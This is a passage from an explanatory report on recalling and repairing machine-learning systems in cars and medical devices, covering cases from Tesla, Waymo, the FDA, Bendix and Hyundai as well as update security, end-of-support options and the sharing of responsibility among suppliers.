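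NHTSA had other reasons for doubt. In preliminary tests with the camera obscured, it found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the remedy. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the third part after releasing it. Unlike a replaced bolt, an over-the-air remedy can keep changing after it is installed, so a regulator who has tested one version may know little about the version on the road a year later.

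Tesla had also sent out two related updates that were not part of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when tyres lose contact with a wet road, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. None of the recall's five parts directly improves the car's grip or control on a wet road, so the hydroplaning update may have been the more relevant repair for the six crashes on slippery roads. Because that update was outside the recall, Tesla did not have to report how many cars had it. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had left both updates out.

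The 98.8% completion rate counts cars that received the software, including those with the single-pull option off. All five crashes after an accidental override may have happened in such cars. NHTSA asked for weekly counts of cars with the option on, which would help show how closely the completion rate reflects use of the option.

More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new American cars in January 2026, after a California judge ruled that the name misled customers. AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) reports that existing owners keep Autopilot. So the adequacy of the remedy still matters for the roughly two million recalled cars.

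### Recalls filed after the repair

Waymo's recall over collisions with gates and chains began after every car had the repair. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 13 May 2024, and ten days later asked Waymo about seven collisions with these barriers. Waymo had already identified such collisions as an area for improvement and was working on the software. It told NHTSA about nine more during the investigation.

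Waymo released the update on 7 November 2024, and the last car received it on 26 December. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The recall covered only software that none of Waymo's cars still used, so NHTSA had no installation to monitor. Waymo also had no owners to notify. Waymo said that the update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but did not say that it had eliminated them.

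The time between the start of a repair and the recall varies widely. In April 2026 Tesla began sending out a fix for its delayed rear-view camera image while it was still assessing how many cars had the fault. It decided on a recall 16 days later, according to BizzyCar's *May 2026 Tesla recall for rearview camera image delay affecting 218868 vehicles* (2026). Tesla began sending the update for the power-steering defect in October 2023 and issued the recall 16 months later, in February 2025, according to the Chinese news report *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (界面新闻, 2026). NHTSA closed its investigation of that defect in June 2026 after finding that complaints had clearly fallen since the update.

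A late filing makes the completion rate look better than it should. The rate was already 99.8% in the first quarterly report on the power-steering recall (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092*, 2026). Cars had been receiving the update for more than a year before the recall, so the figure is almost useless for judging how quickly they got it.

Manufacturers are right to release a repair as soon as it is ready, even before reporting the defect, because waiting would leave people driving with a known defect. Delaying the report is harder to defend because owners who see only "improvements" in the release notes may postpone an update that contains a safety repair, and other manufacturers miss the chance to look for the same weakness in their own cars. The five-day reporting deadline gives limited protection against such delays because it runs from the day the manufacturer determines that a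 defect exists, and engineers can fix a behaviour long before then.

Some safety updates never lead to a recall. In 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla to explain why it had sent out an Autopilot safety enhancement without one, according to Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety*. In April 2026, however, the agency accepted software updates without a recall for a feature that lets an owner move a Tesla remotely. Tesla had improved the feature's detection of obstacles, gates and blocked cameras. NHTSA closed its inquiry because the incidents were rare and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

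Whether a failure will lead to a recall is hard to predict from these cases. Waymo's sixteen collisions with barriers caused no injuries either, but led to a recall. One relevant difference may be that Waymo's cars carry passengers through ordinary traffic, while owners use the Tesla feature over short distances at low speed.

In February 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the use of "recall" for an over-the-air update "anachronistic and just flat wrong". He has a point about ordinary usage, because most people take the word to mean that they must bring the car in. Owners who receive many recall notices that require nothing of them may also start to ignore the ones that require a visit to a dealer.

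In law, "recall" refers to the defect and the duties that follow from it, regardless of how the repair is delivered. An ordinary update comes with no public defect report, no count of repaired cars and no remedy for NHTSA to examine in a recall query. NHTSA would have had much less information for its Autopilot inquiry if Tesla had released its five changes as new features. A notice headed "Safety recall: no visit needed" would remove most of the confusion about the word and keep the legal duties.

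### Recalls of medical AI

A medical device recall can also leave the device in place, because FDA recalls include corrections, such as software updates or new instructions, as well as removals. Unlike NHTSA, the FDA sorts recalls by danger, from class I, where there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, to class III, where harm is unlikely.

In 2025 Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues published a study of recalls among AI medical devices in JAMA Health Forum. They matched the 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, so about 6% of the devices had at least one recall, and those had three on average. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

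Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (tests on patients or their data). The researchers suggest that the FDA's main route to market, which often requires no such tests, may let early failures through. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. This may be because investors press them to launch early, or because large companies sell more units and are better at finding and reporting faults.

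The 43% probably overstates how early recalls come. The FDA authorised many of these devices only in the last few years of the study, so recalls in their third or fourth year could not yet appear in the data. The 6% also doesn't measure how many devices have a defective model. A scanner that contains AI can be recalled for a faulty cable, and a model that misses cases without anyone noticing, as Epic's sepsis model shows can easily happen, may never be recalled.

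Installing a repair on hospital devices can take longer than sending one to cars. Hospitals often keep devices off the internet or behind strict network controls, so a technician may have to visit. A manufacturer with 4,000 scanners and 40 technicians, each updating two scanners a day, needs 50 working days. A busy emergency department may have no spare scanner to use in the meantime. The hospital may also want to test whether the new version still exchanges data correctly with its patient records.

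A repaired model can also change how staff work. If the new version raises twice as many alerts, a hospital may need more nurses to respond. While the update is being rolled out, a doctor who works at two sites may use the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, so each device should display its version clearly.

After a medical model is repaired, hospitals may also need to recheck its past results, because a patient whose tumour it missed last spring may still benefit from a correct diagnosis now. This is rarely necessary with cars, since a car that wrongly passed a school bus without hitting anyone does no later harm through that mistake. A hospital that has kept the images can run them through the repaired model and have doctors review the cases in which the answer changed. If it re-examines 50,000 scans and the answer changes in 1% of them, doctors will have 500 cases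 to review, and many of the changes may be false alarms. The manufacturer should therefore tell hospitals which patients the defect could have affected, as well as where to find the update.

### The update channel as a target

A software update channel that can repair two million cars within months can also deliver harmful software to them. An attacker who gains control of the channel could do this without access to any individual car. This makes the channel a shared point of failure, even for a fleet whose cars run different machine learning models. Regulators and manufacturers rely mainly on digital signatures to protect it.

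To sign an update, the manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which it sends with the file. Each car stores the matching public key and uses it to check the signature against the hash of the file it received. If anyone has changed even one bit of the file, the check fails and the car rejects the update. The public key can verify signatures but cannot make them, so an attacker who takes one car apart cannot sign software for the others.

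A valid signature does not show that software is safe, and it would not have prevented the school-bus defect in Waymo's August 2025 release. Signatures also fail if an attacker steals the secret key. Requiring signatures from several keys reduces this risk. If each of three keys has a 1% chance of theft and the car requires two valid signatures, the chance that an attacker can sign an update falls to about 0.03%. As with redundant sensors, this assumes independent failures, so three keys stored on one server offer little more protection than one.

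An old update still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known weakness, such as one that misreads a certain altered road sign. Rollback protection prevents this. The car stores the number of the newest version it has accepted and rejects any version with a lower number.

Rollback protection stops a car from installing older software, so it conflicts with one of the best responses to a regression, going back to the previous version. The usual solution is for the manufacturer to release the old software again under a new, higher version number. It has to prepare for this before a regression appears, because the people who hold the signing keys may be unavailable when it does. An attacker can also block updates so that a car keeps its old defect. If the car is meant to receive a newly signed message every few days, it can at least detect when the messages stop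 and warn the owner.

Security measures can also cause fleet-wide failures. In November 2023 Rivian sent an update with the wrong security certificates, the files used to verify the keys, and the main displays in some cars stopped working. Wassym Bensaid, then its head of software, explained on Reddit that someone had sent the wrong build. A staged rollout limits the damage from such mistakes, as it does for a defective model.

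UN Regulation 156 sets international rules for vehicle software updates. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The United States has not adopted it and does not take part in the underlying agreement on vehicle approval. Under the regulation, a manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a sound system for managing updates. The authority then issues a certificate, which the manufacturer must renew at least every three years. The manufacturer must also record which software each approved vehicle type runs, check that an update suits the cars that will receive it, and assess whether the update affects other systems needed for safe driving.

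That last requirement would be relevant to a defect like Waymo's, in which new predictions caused an older, unchanged feature to misbehave. The manufacturer must have a process for looking for such interactions, though its engineers may still miss them.

For over-the-air updates, the regulation also requires the car to have enough power to finish the installation. If the update fails or stops halfway, the car must restore the previous version or go into a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the user what the update is for and which functions will be unavailable while it installs, and must prevent driving during that time if driving would be unsafe.

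Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates but lets them choose the method, which in practice is signing. The duty to restore the previous version applies to failed installations and does not protect against an attacker who deliberately installs an old version. For that, manufacturers must also follow Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, which requires them to assess threats such as stolen keys, manipulated updates and attacks that stop an urgent repair from reaching the cars.

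## Keeping old units safe over a long service life

A manufacturer can repair an old car's machine learning system only if it still has an update that the car's computer can run. Cars and hospital equipment stay in use much longer than the computers, models and network services they depend on. The support period, during which the manufacturer supplies repairs and updates, can therefore end many years before owners scrap the last unit.

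The average American car or light truck was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). AAPEX's *What is the average age of a vehicle in the United States?* (2025) uses the same data and reports averages of 14.5 years for passenger cars and 11.9 for light trucks. IBISWorld's *Average age of vehicle fleet in the US* forecasts an average of 13.0 years for the whole fleet in 2026.

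These are the ages of vehicles still on the road, most of which will be driven for years more. Owners scrap about 4.5% of the country's 289 million vehicles a year. If that rate held steady, a vehicle would last about 22 years on average (1/0.045). Medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, according to a September 2022 FBI warning to health-care companies about outdated devices.

Tesla introduced driving computers in 2019 and 2023 and plans another for 2027. At that pace, it will introduce about five generations of computer during the life of a car that lasts 22 years.

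### Defects found after support ends

In the earlier example, a fleet of 3,000 units had 36 failures during a 12-day repair. Suppose 150 of those units, or 5%, are out of support and will stay in use for another eight years on average. Together they have only 0.15 failures a day, but that adds up to about 440 over eight years, twelve times as many as the whole fleet had during the repair.

The harm grows faster than the gap between service life and support. Suppose that a unit lasts *L* years, that support ends after *S* years, and that someone finds one new defect a year. A defect found in year *t*, after support has ended, remains for the other *L − t* years. Adding these up gives

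*(L − S)²/2* defect-years per unit.

With a 20-year life and 10 years of support, the total is 50. Extending support to 15 years halves the gap and cuts the total to 12.5, a quarter of what it was. The last years of a unit's life matter less because a defect found then has little time left to cause harm. (If the manufacturer stops reading reports when support ends, people will find fewer defects, but the undiscovered ones still cause failures.)

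### What goes wrong as a unit ages

A frozen model can get worse because the world changes. New kinds of vehicle appear on the road, and cities repaint lanes and change their signals. These changes raise *r* in the exposure formula, the number of triggers each unit encounters. Hospitals can change much faster than roads. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because it was raising spurious alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attributed these alerts to the change in patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

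Sensors also change. A camera's lens gets scratched, a garage fits a windscreen with slightly different glass, or a hospital replaces the detector in an X-ray machine. The model then receives images that differ from its training data. Even a better sensor can cause this problem, so a technician who replaces a worn camera with a newer type may also need to install a new machine learning model.

To retrain an old model, engineers need its training data, its code and the exact versions of the tools that converted it to run on the unit's computer. Companies lose these when, for example, a data licence expires, a hospital withdraws its records, or a chip maker stops updating the compiler. Engineers can start again with new data and tools, but the result is effectively a new model, with its own negative flips. Companies can keep a working copy of the whole build system at little cost while the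 product is on sale, but may be unable to recreate it ten years later.

Cars also stay in use longer than the mobile networks they connect to. When AT&T shut down its 3G network in February 2022, many older cars in the United States lost automatic crash calls and other connected services. If a car with a trained model lost its connection, it could no longer send failure reports or receive repairs remotely, and the manufacturer would have to rely on owners and workshops for both.

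Sometimes the manufacturer goes out of business. When the electric-car maker Fisker went bankrupt in June 2024, about 11,000 of its Ocean cars were left dependent on a company that was closing down. Fisker first planned to make owners pay the labour costs of recall repairs, and the US government objected. Privately owned cars stay in use after their manufacturer closes, whereas a robotaxi operator that closes usually takes its cars off the road, as Cruise did.

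### How a fleet splits into configurations

Suppose a manufacturer has sold cars with four different computers and three sets of sensors in two regions with different traffic rules. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible configurations, and a fifth computer would raise that to 30. A repair that works in one configuration may fail in another, because the model may run too slowly on an older computer or detect a hazard later with older cameras.

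A staged rollout is much less likely to reveal a faulty update in such a fleet. If 3,000 cars are spread evenly over 24 configurations, each configuration has only 125 cars. In the earlier example, a car met a certain trigger once in 50 days, and a faulty update made it fail at one trigger in twenty. Testing the update on all 125 cars for 14 days gives 35 encounters, and the fault goes undetected 17% of the time. In a rare configuration with 20 cars, it goes undetected 75% of the time.

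Engineers may not have to test all 24 configurations. Some may never have been built, because manufacturers often change the computer and cameras together. Testing 12 well-chosen configurations is enough to include every pairing of computer with sensors, computer with region, and sensors with region, though it could miss a fault that occurs only with one particular combination of all three. Engineers can easily replay recorded drives for all 24, but they have to use the real computers to find faults in timing or heat, so they must keep old computers in the laboratory.

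A fleet split across versions also has some of the benefits of diversity, but the manufacturer did not choose the versions for that purpose, and the oldest probably has the fewest engineers working on it.

### Tesla's older driving computers

Tesla fitted cars with a driving computer called Hardware 3 from early 2019 to early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). About four million cars have it. Tesla sold Full Self-Driving (FSD) to their owners on the understanding that the hardware was enough for full autonomy, and some paid between $8,000 and $15,000, according to Teslarati's *Tesla confirmed HW3 can't do Unsupervised FSD* (2026).

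On 22 April 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive without supervision. His reason was that it has one eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4 (also called AI4), and that bandwidth is the bottleneck for the kind of model Tesla uses (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

Memory bandwidth is how much data a computer can move between its main memory and its processor each second. 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026), a Chinese report, gives it as 48 gigabytes a second for Hardware 3 and 384 for Hardware 4. A large model's weights don't fit in the processor's small on-chip memory, so the computer has to read them from main memory each time it runs the model. If the weights take up 4 gigabytes (an invented figure), Hardware 4 can read them at most 96 times a second and Hardware 3 only 12 times. A car going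 40 mph travels about 1.5 metres in the time Hardware 3 takes to read the weights once, and a model that produces its output in several steps has to read them several times for each decision.

Tesla distilled V14, its software for Hardware 4, into a smaller model called V14 Lite for its older cars. The small model has its own weights and can make mistakes that the large one doesn't. If Tesla corrects a defect in V14, it has to distil and test the Lite version again before the older cars get the fix.

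Tesla began releasing V14 Lite in late June 2026 and released it widely on 21 July. Owners then reported that their driving computers were overheating. 快科技's *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑！大量车主报过热罢工 有人直接烧坏* (2026), which summarises an Electrek article, describes circuit boards hotter than 90°C, the temperature at which Tesla's software registers a fault, including one measured at 96°C. FSD shut off until the computer cooled, and some computers failed completely and had to be replaced.

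Tesla has not confirmed that the V14 Lite update damaged any computer. A heavier model would plausibly produce more heat, and the reports multiplied as the update spread. But the same fault code appeared years before V14 Lite, often because of low coolant or a blocked radiator, and July is hot in most countries where Tesla sells cars. Comparing failures in cars with and without the update, at the same outdoor temperature, would largely settle whether the update causes them.

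There is also little evidence on how well the smaller model drives. In *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, Lambert (2026) reported an owner's claim that version 14.1 Lite drove over a log at 32 mph. One event can't show that Lite is worse than the version on Hardware 4, because nobody drove a Hardware 4 car at the same log.

The gap between old and new cars has since widened. Tesla began sending FSD V15 to cars in North America on 21 November, and says that it handles critical safety scenarios 25 times better than the previous version, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Musk had said in April that V15 would run on Hardware 4. Even if the true improvement is much smaller, owners of older cars are missing it. Access also depends on location, since Tesla planned to release V14 Lite in the United States before other countries, as Teslarati reported. *Tesla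 admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD* (Ro, 2026) describes a planned successor to Hardware 4 with twice the memory, which will add another version.

### What Tesla has offered the owners

In April Musk offered FSD buyers a discounted trade-in for a car with Hardware 4, or a new computer and cameras in their existing car. He said service centres would be too slow and Tesla would need "micro-factories" in large cities to do the work. He expected it would eventually make sense to convert all Hardware 3 cars.

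If Tesla built 20 such factories and each converted 50 cars a day on 250 days a year, converting all four million cars would take 16 years, and owners would scrap many of them first. An outside analyst estimated that a paid conversion might cost $3,000 to $5,000, or $12 billion to $20 billion for the whole group. Converting only the cars of people who paid for FSD would cost less than $6.5 billion, even at $5,000 each, because Tesla had nearly 1.3 million paying FSD customers in April, including subscribers and owners of newer cars that wouldn't need converting.

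The conversion is technically possible. In August, hobbyists put the newer computer into a 2022 Model 3, according to 新浪汽车. They used adapters to keep the camera cables, but every camera needs replacing because the old ones are 1.2 megapixels and the new ones are 5. The car could drive, and the first new camera worked. This is far from a tested retrofit that a manufacturer could install in thousands of cars a week.

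Tesla has announced no timetable. In October shareholders ranked a question about free upgrades fifth on their list for the company's earnings call. Tesla skipped it but answered lower-ranked questions, and nobody mentioned a retrofit during the call, as Lambert (2026) noted in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

At the annual meeting on 3 December, a shareholder asked whether owners could transfer FSD from a Hardware 3 car to a new one and receive a discount. Musk said yes but gave no amount, date or conditions, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). An earlier transfer programme required owners to take delivery of the new car by 31 March 2026, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfer Program* describes it as no longer available. Hale (2026) reported in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* that the page still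 listed the programme as unavailable two days after Musk's answer.

A new car would not yet give these owners what they paid for either. Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only within its robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

A trade-in compensates the owner but doesn't make the old car safer. Under the earlier programme, Tesla removed FSD from the old car when it transferred the package to the new one. If the next owner can subscribe to FSD, the old computer goes back to running it. Even without FSD, the car still has its simpler driver assistance, which also needs repairs.

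The dispute over Hardware 3's inability to drive unsupervised is mainly about a promise, because a human is supposed to supervise these cars anyway. But the hardware could also become a recall problem. NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility covers about 3.2 million cars, which must include many with Hardware 3. If the agency finds a defect, Tesla will need a remedy that works with the old computer and cameras, or will have to replace them.

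### Insulin pumps that nobody could update

In June 2019 the FDA warned patients that someone nearby with the right skills could connect by radio to several older Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and change their settings, giving the patient too much or too little insulin. Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with new software, so the FDA advised patients to switch to other models. Medtronic identified about 4,000 American patients who might still be using the older pumps.

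Some patients had chosen these pumps because of the weakness. Volunteers had written free software that read a glucose sensor and used the same open radio link to adjust the insulin automatically. Newer pumps lacked this open link, so patients bought discontinued ones second-hand. Accepting a safer pump could mean losing a treatment that worked well, at a time when few commercial products did the same job.

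The pumps had a security flaw and didn't use a trained model, but a manufacturer whose devices run an old diagnostic model would face the same difficulty, because offering a replacement doesn't take the old device out of use. Some owners never hear of the offer, and others have good reasons to refuse it.

### What the law requires

American recall law requires a free remedy only if the first buyer bought the vehicle no more than 15 years before the recall notice. For older vehicles, the manufacturer must still notify owners of the defect but may charge for the repair. Congress raised the limit from 10 years in 2015, and the average passenger car's age is already within six months of the new limit. A Hardware 3 Tesla sold new in early 2019 is covered until early 2034 and may stay in use for another seven years after that.

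Within the 15 years, the manufacturer must repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation, even if the repair needs a new computer. But this duty applies only to safety defects. No federal rule requires a carmaker to keep improving a machine learning model that has fallen behind newer ones. At some point falling behind may become a defect, but regulators have no agreed test for when that happens.

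Medical devices in the United States have no equivalent age limit, and the rules for their software are mostly about security. Since 29 March 2023, anyone applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The manufacturer must supply updates on a regular cycle, and sooner for critical weaknesses, but Congress set no minimum number of years for doing so. Devices authorised before that date are exempt until the manufacturer files a new application for a change, and a manufacturer that has stopped developing a device has no reason to file one.

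For those older devices, the FDA relies largely on advice. In 2023 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, to which the agency belongs, defined a legacy device as one of any age that nobody can reasonably protect against current cybersecurity threats. In nonbinding guidance, the forum recommends that manufacturers tell hospitals early when support will end, so that the hospitals can budget for a replacement.

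The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general right to support. Manufacturers must fix security weaknesses in a product for as long as people can be expected to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. As adopted in 2024, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited weaknesses from 11 September 2026 and to meet the other main duties from 11 December 2027.

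However, the act excludes type-approved vehicles and medical devices because both have their own rules. UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity until no vehicle of the type is in use, rather than for a fixed period, but it does not guarantee each owner a free update. European medical device law requires manufacturers to monitor a device throughout its lifetime but lets them state how long that lifetime is, so a hospital may use a scanner for 20 years when its stated lifetime is ten.

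Nearly all of these support duties are about protecting against attackers. A manufacturer could meet every cybersecurity duty without retraining a model that has become worse at recognising pedestrians because their clothes or vehicles have changed, since nobody has exploited a weakness.

### Choices at the end of support

When a manufacturer can no longer maintain a model, it has five main options, and they put the cost on different people.

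| Choice | Effect on a defect | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofit newer hardware | A supported model can replace the old one | The manufacturer if a recall or promise requires it, otherwise the owner |
| Restrict the function | Units meet fewer triggers | The owner, who loses some of its use |
| Switch the function off | The defect does no more harm, but the function does no more good | The owner, unless the manufacturer gives a refund |
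| Buy the unit back | The defect disappears if the unit is scrapped | The manufacturer |
| Leave it running | The defect remains for the rest of the unit's life | Owners, insurers and the people who get hurt |

Retrofitting makes most sense for fairly new units. A $4,000 conversion is reasonable for a five-year-old car worth $20,000, but the manufacturer could buy back a 15-year-old car worth $4,000 for the same money. A buy-back improves safety only if the manufacturer scraps the car or repairs it before reselling it.

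Switching off is the right default for software that drives without supervision, since a driverless car needs someone to watch for defects and repair them. Switching off functions that only assist a driver can do more harm than good. Suppose that automatic emergency braking in 100,000 cars prevents 200 collisions a year and causes 5 by braking unnecessarily. If after ten years without updates it prevents only 150 and causes 20, switching it off would still add 130 collisions a year.

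A middle option is to restrict when and where the system works. A manufacturer could limit an old lane-keeping system to motorways in daylight, where its model has changed least. It needs to install such limits in the car before support ends, because a restriction that depends on a server will fail when the server shuts down. It should also tell owners well beforehand, since a driver used to the car steering at night may not notice at once that it no longer does.

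Leaving units running is often cheapest for the manufacturer, and support costs more per unit as the fleet shrinks. Suppose keeping engineers, test computers and a build system for one old model costs $20 million a year. That is $20 per car when a million are on the road and $400 when 50,000 are left. If the remaining owners had to pay, many would refuse, and pedestrians would bear part of the risk.

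Collecting the money at sale avoids this. Ten extra years of support at $20 million a year would cost $200 per car for a million cars, less any interest the money earns. The manufacturer could hold the money in a separate fund and deposit the code, data and build tools with a third party, so that another company could continue the repairs if the manufacturer went bankrupt. Buyers would pay slightly more for a new car, and they could compare support periods as they compare warranties.

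## Dividing responsibility between suppliers, manufacturers and operators

A carmaker often cannot repair a model in its own cars because another company trained it. The carmaker has to recall the cars, the supplier has the weights and training data, and a third company may have chosen the settings that determine when a detection triggers braking. One supplier's defect can also affect several brands, whose makers may not know they share it.

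### What each company knows and can change

A pedestrian detector, for example, can pass through seven kinds of company between the first recording and the street.

| Company | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labelling company | Where the recordings come from and what instructions the labellers followed | The examples and labels |
| Maker of the base model | How it trained the general model, but rarely which products use it | The base model's weights |
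| Perception supplier | The detector's weights, training data and test results | The weights, by retraining |
| System integrator | How a detection leads to braking or steering | Thresholds, driving rules and checks |
| Vehicle or device maker | Which versions it sold, warranty claims, complaints and sometimes logs | The installation, the functions on offer and the updates |
| Operator | Where and when the units work, and how they fail there | Routes, hours and staffing |
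| Remote-assistance contractor | What the unit asked and what its staff saw | The answers, training and number of staff |

Suppose the labelling instructions for a pedestrian detector exclude people who are more than half hidden. The detector then ignores a child stepping out from behind a parked van. The operator may notice that its cars brake late near parked vans, and it can avoid streets where vans park. The integrator can lower the detection threshold, which helps only if the detector gives hidden people a low score instead of none. The supplier can retrain the detector, but using the same labels would reproduce the mistake. Finding the cause requires reading the labelling instructions, which the operator has probably never seen.

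A base model is a network trained on general data so that others can train it further for a particular task. Its maker can test what the model can do, but not whether it is safe in a product the maker knows nothing about. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs limits on how hard it can press against frail people, while in a factory the main protection may be a way to switch it off before maintenance. They consider it fundamental to be able to trace safety evidence from the base model to the finished product, partly because this helps allocate responsibility.

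Some companies do several of these jobs themselves. Waymo develops its driving system, owns the cars and operates the service, so its engineers can compare a failure on the street with the software that caused it. A hospital that buys a sepsis model has less control. It often chooses the alert threshold, which makes it an integrator, but it cannot retrain the model.

A large supplier's technology can be in more cars than many carmakers have on the road. Mobileye, which sells camera-based driver assistance, reports that more than 8 million vehicles from 18 brands send it mapping data. A defect in a part these vehicles share could affect many brands at once, although they do not all run the same machine learning model.

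### One brake controller in five brands of truck

Bendix, an American maker of truck brakes, sells a computer called the EC80 that controls antilock brakes. Cruise control and automatic emergency braking also depend on it. In October 2024 Bendix recalled the EC80 because of a fault in ordinary software, not in a trained model, but the same companies would have to handle a defect in a trained model.

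The EC80 reads a signal that the trailer sends along the power cable, and uses it only to control a warning lamp in the cab. Electrical noise could corrupt this signal, especially in trucks pulling several trailers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V915* (2026), filed by the truck maker Paccar, messages of the wrong length then overflowed the memory reserved for them and overwrote other data. The controller could stop working, which would disable stability control, or, very rarely, brake the wrong axle.

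Bendix began receiving a small but growing number of reports in 2023. Its *24E086 Chronology* explains why the company took so long to connect them. Each version of the software arranged its memory differently, so the same overflow had different effects in different trucks, or none at all. None of the stored fault codes Bendix reviewed showed that the antilock brakes had stopped working, and some wrongly suggested that the truck was due for a service. Bendix also read a competitor's service bulletin about what appeared to be the same problem, so a truck maker might not have avoided it by changing supplier.

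Bendix made recall decisions on 8 and 11 October 2024 and told Volvo Trucks on 11 October. Volvo decided to recall its trucks on 17 October and filed on 23 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-790* (2024). Volvo also held back new trucks until they had the corrected software.

Bendix first notified Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, on 28 October. On 12 November it said its analysis did not support the conclusion that Paccar's trucks had the defect. Bendix reversed this nine days later, and Paccar decided on a recall on 2 December, 35 days after the first notice and 11 days after the correction. The delay came mostly from uncertainty about which versions of the EC80 the fault affected.

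The trucking magazine Land Line reported that the recall first covered more than 400,000 controllers and grew to over 700,000 when Bendix added Paccar. The repair figures in the table come from four 2026 NHTSA reports: *Recall Quarterly Report 24V790* for Volvo, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V792* for Mack, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V818* for International and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V915* for Paccar.

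| Truck maker | Recall (2024) | Trucks | Repaired by the first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Decided 17 October | 124,949 | 69% |
| Mack | Issued in late October | 59,338 | 69% |
| International | Issued in late October | 105,276 | 81% |
| Paccar | Decided 2 December | 220,764 | 70% |

Nearly 143,000 trucks still had the old software more than a year after the recalls began, because a dealer has to reprogram each one. The list of affected units was also incomplete, so Bendix widened the recall in November 2025 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E073*). International then had to recall more trucks (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V817*).

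When Bendix filed its recall, it knew of 56 warranty cases that might be related. Paccar later counted 2,505 possibly related claims, the earliest from March 2021, two years before Bendix first noticed a problem. Many of those claims may have had other causes, but even if only a tenth were related, Paccar had more than four times as many as Bendix, the company that could repair the software.

A recall can also cross brands when one carmaker builds cars for another. According to NHTSA, Toyota decided in October 2025 to recall 1,024,407 US vehicles whose parking-assist computer ran one supplier's software. The rear-view image could freeze for nearly two seconds. WardsAuto identified the supplier as Denso and reported that Subaru dealers would repair the Solterra, an electric car Subaru developed with Toyota. Transport Canada lists a Solterra camera recall under Subaru, so someone who searched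 only for Toyota's recalls would miss it.

### From sudden braking to the camera's settings

Hyundai took 16 months to get from its first investigation of unexpected braking to a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) describes each step.

Hyundai's American safety office opened the investigation on 11 January 2025, after an owner complained. It reviewed field reports and began exchanging data with Mobis, which supplied the front camera. In June its staff reproduced the braking twice in Hyundai's own cars, which made it unlikely that the problem came from one owner's driving or one badly repaired car.

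From July to October, Hyundai collected data remotely from several models, and Mobis helped analyse the data. The two companies examined the camera software together in September and tested vehicles together in November. The software used the car's speed, the driver's actions and the distance to nearby vehicles to decide when a crash was imminent. The companies traced the braking to the software's settings, which were too cautious and made the car brake earlier than drivers expected.

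The camera may therefore have detected the other vehicles correctly. The remedy is new software with different settings, and Hyundai did not need to replace the camera. Engineers tested a prototype in February 2026, and a factory in Ulsan, South Korea, began installing the revised software on 12 March.

Hyundai proposed a service campaign to NHTSA that month. After hearing the agency's views, it decided on 11 May to recall 421,078 vehicles. By then it had 376 reports, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai planned to notify owners in July, four months after the first new cars had the repair.

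The filing identifies Mobis as the camera's manufacturer but does not specify which company chose the settings. The fault lies with Mobis, the supplier, if it chose them, but with Hyundai's order if Hyundai asked for early braking and Mobis delivered it. The repair is the same either way, but who chose the settings may determine who pays for it.

Waymo decided to send out a repair only 38 days after the first known school-bus event. The cases differ in many ways, but Waymo already had the logs, the software and the cars, while Hyundai first had to reproduce an owner's complaint and then work through the evidence with another company.

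### Faults that the integrator creates or hides

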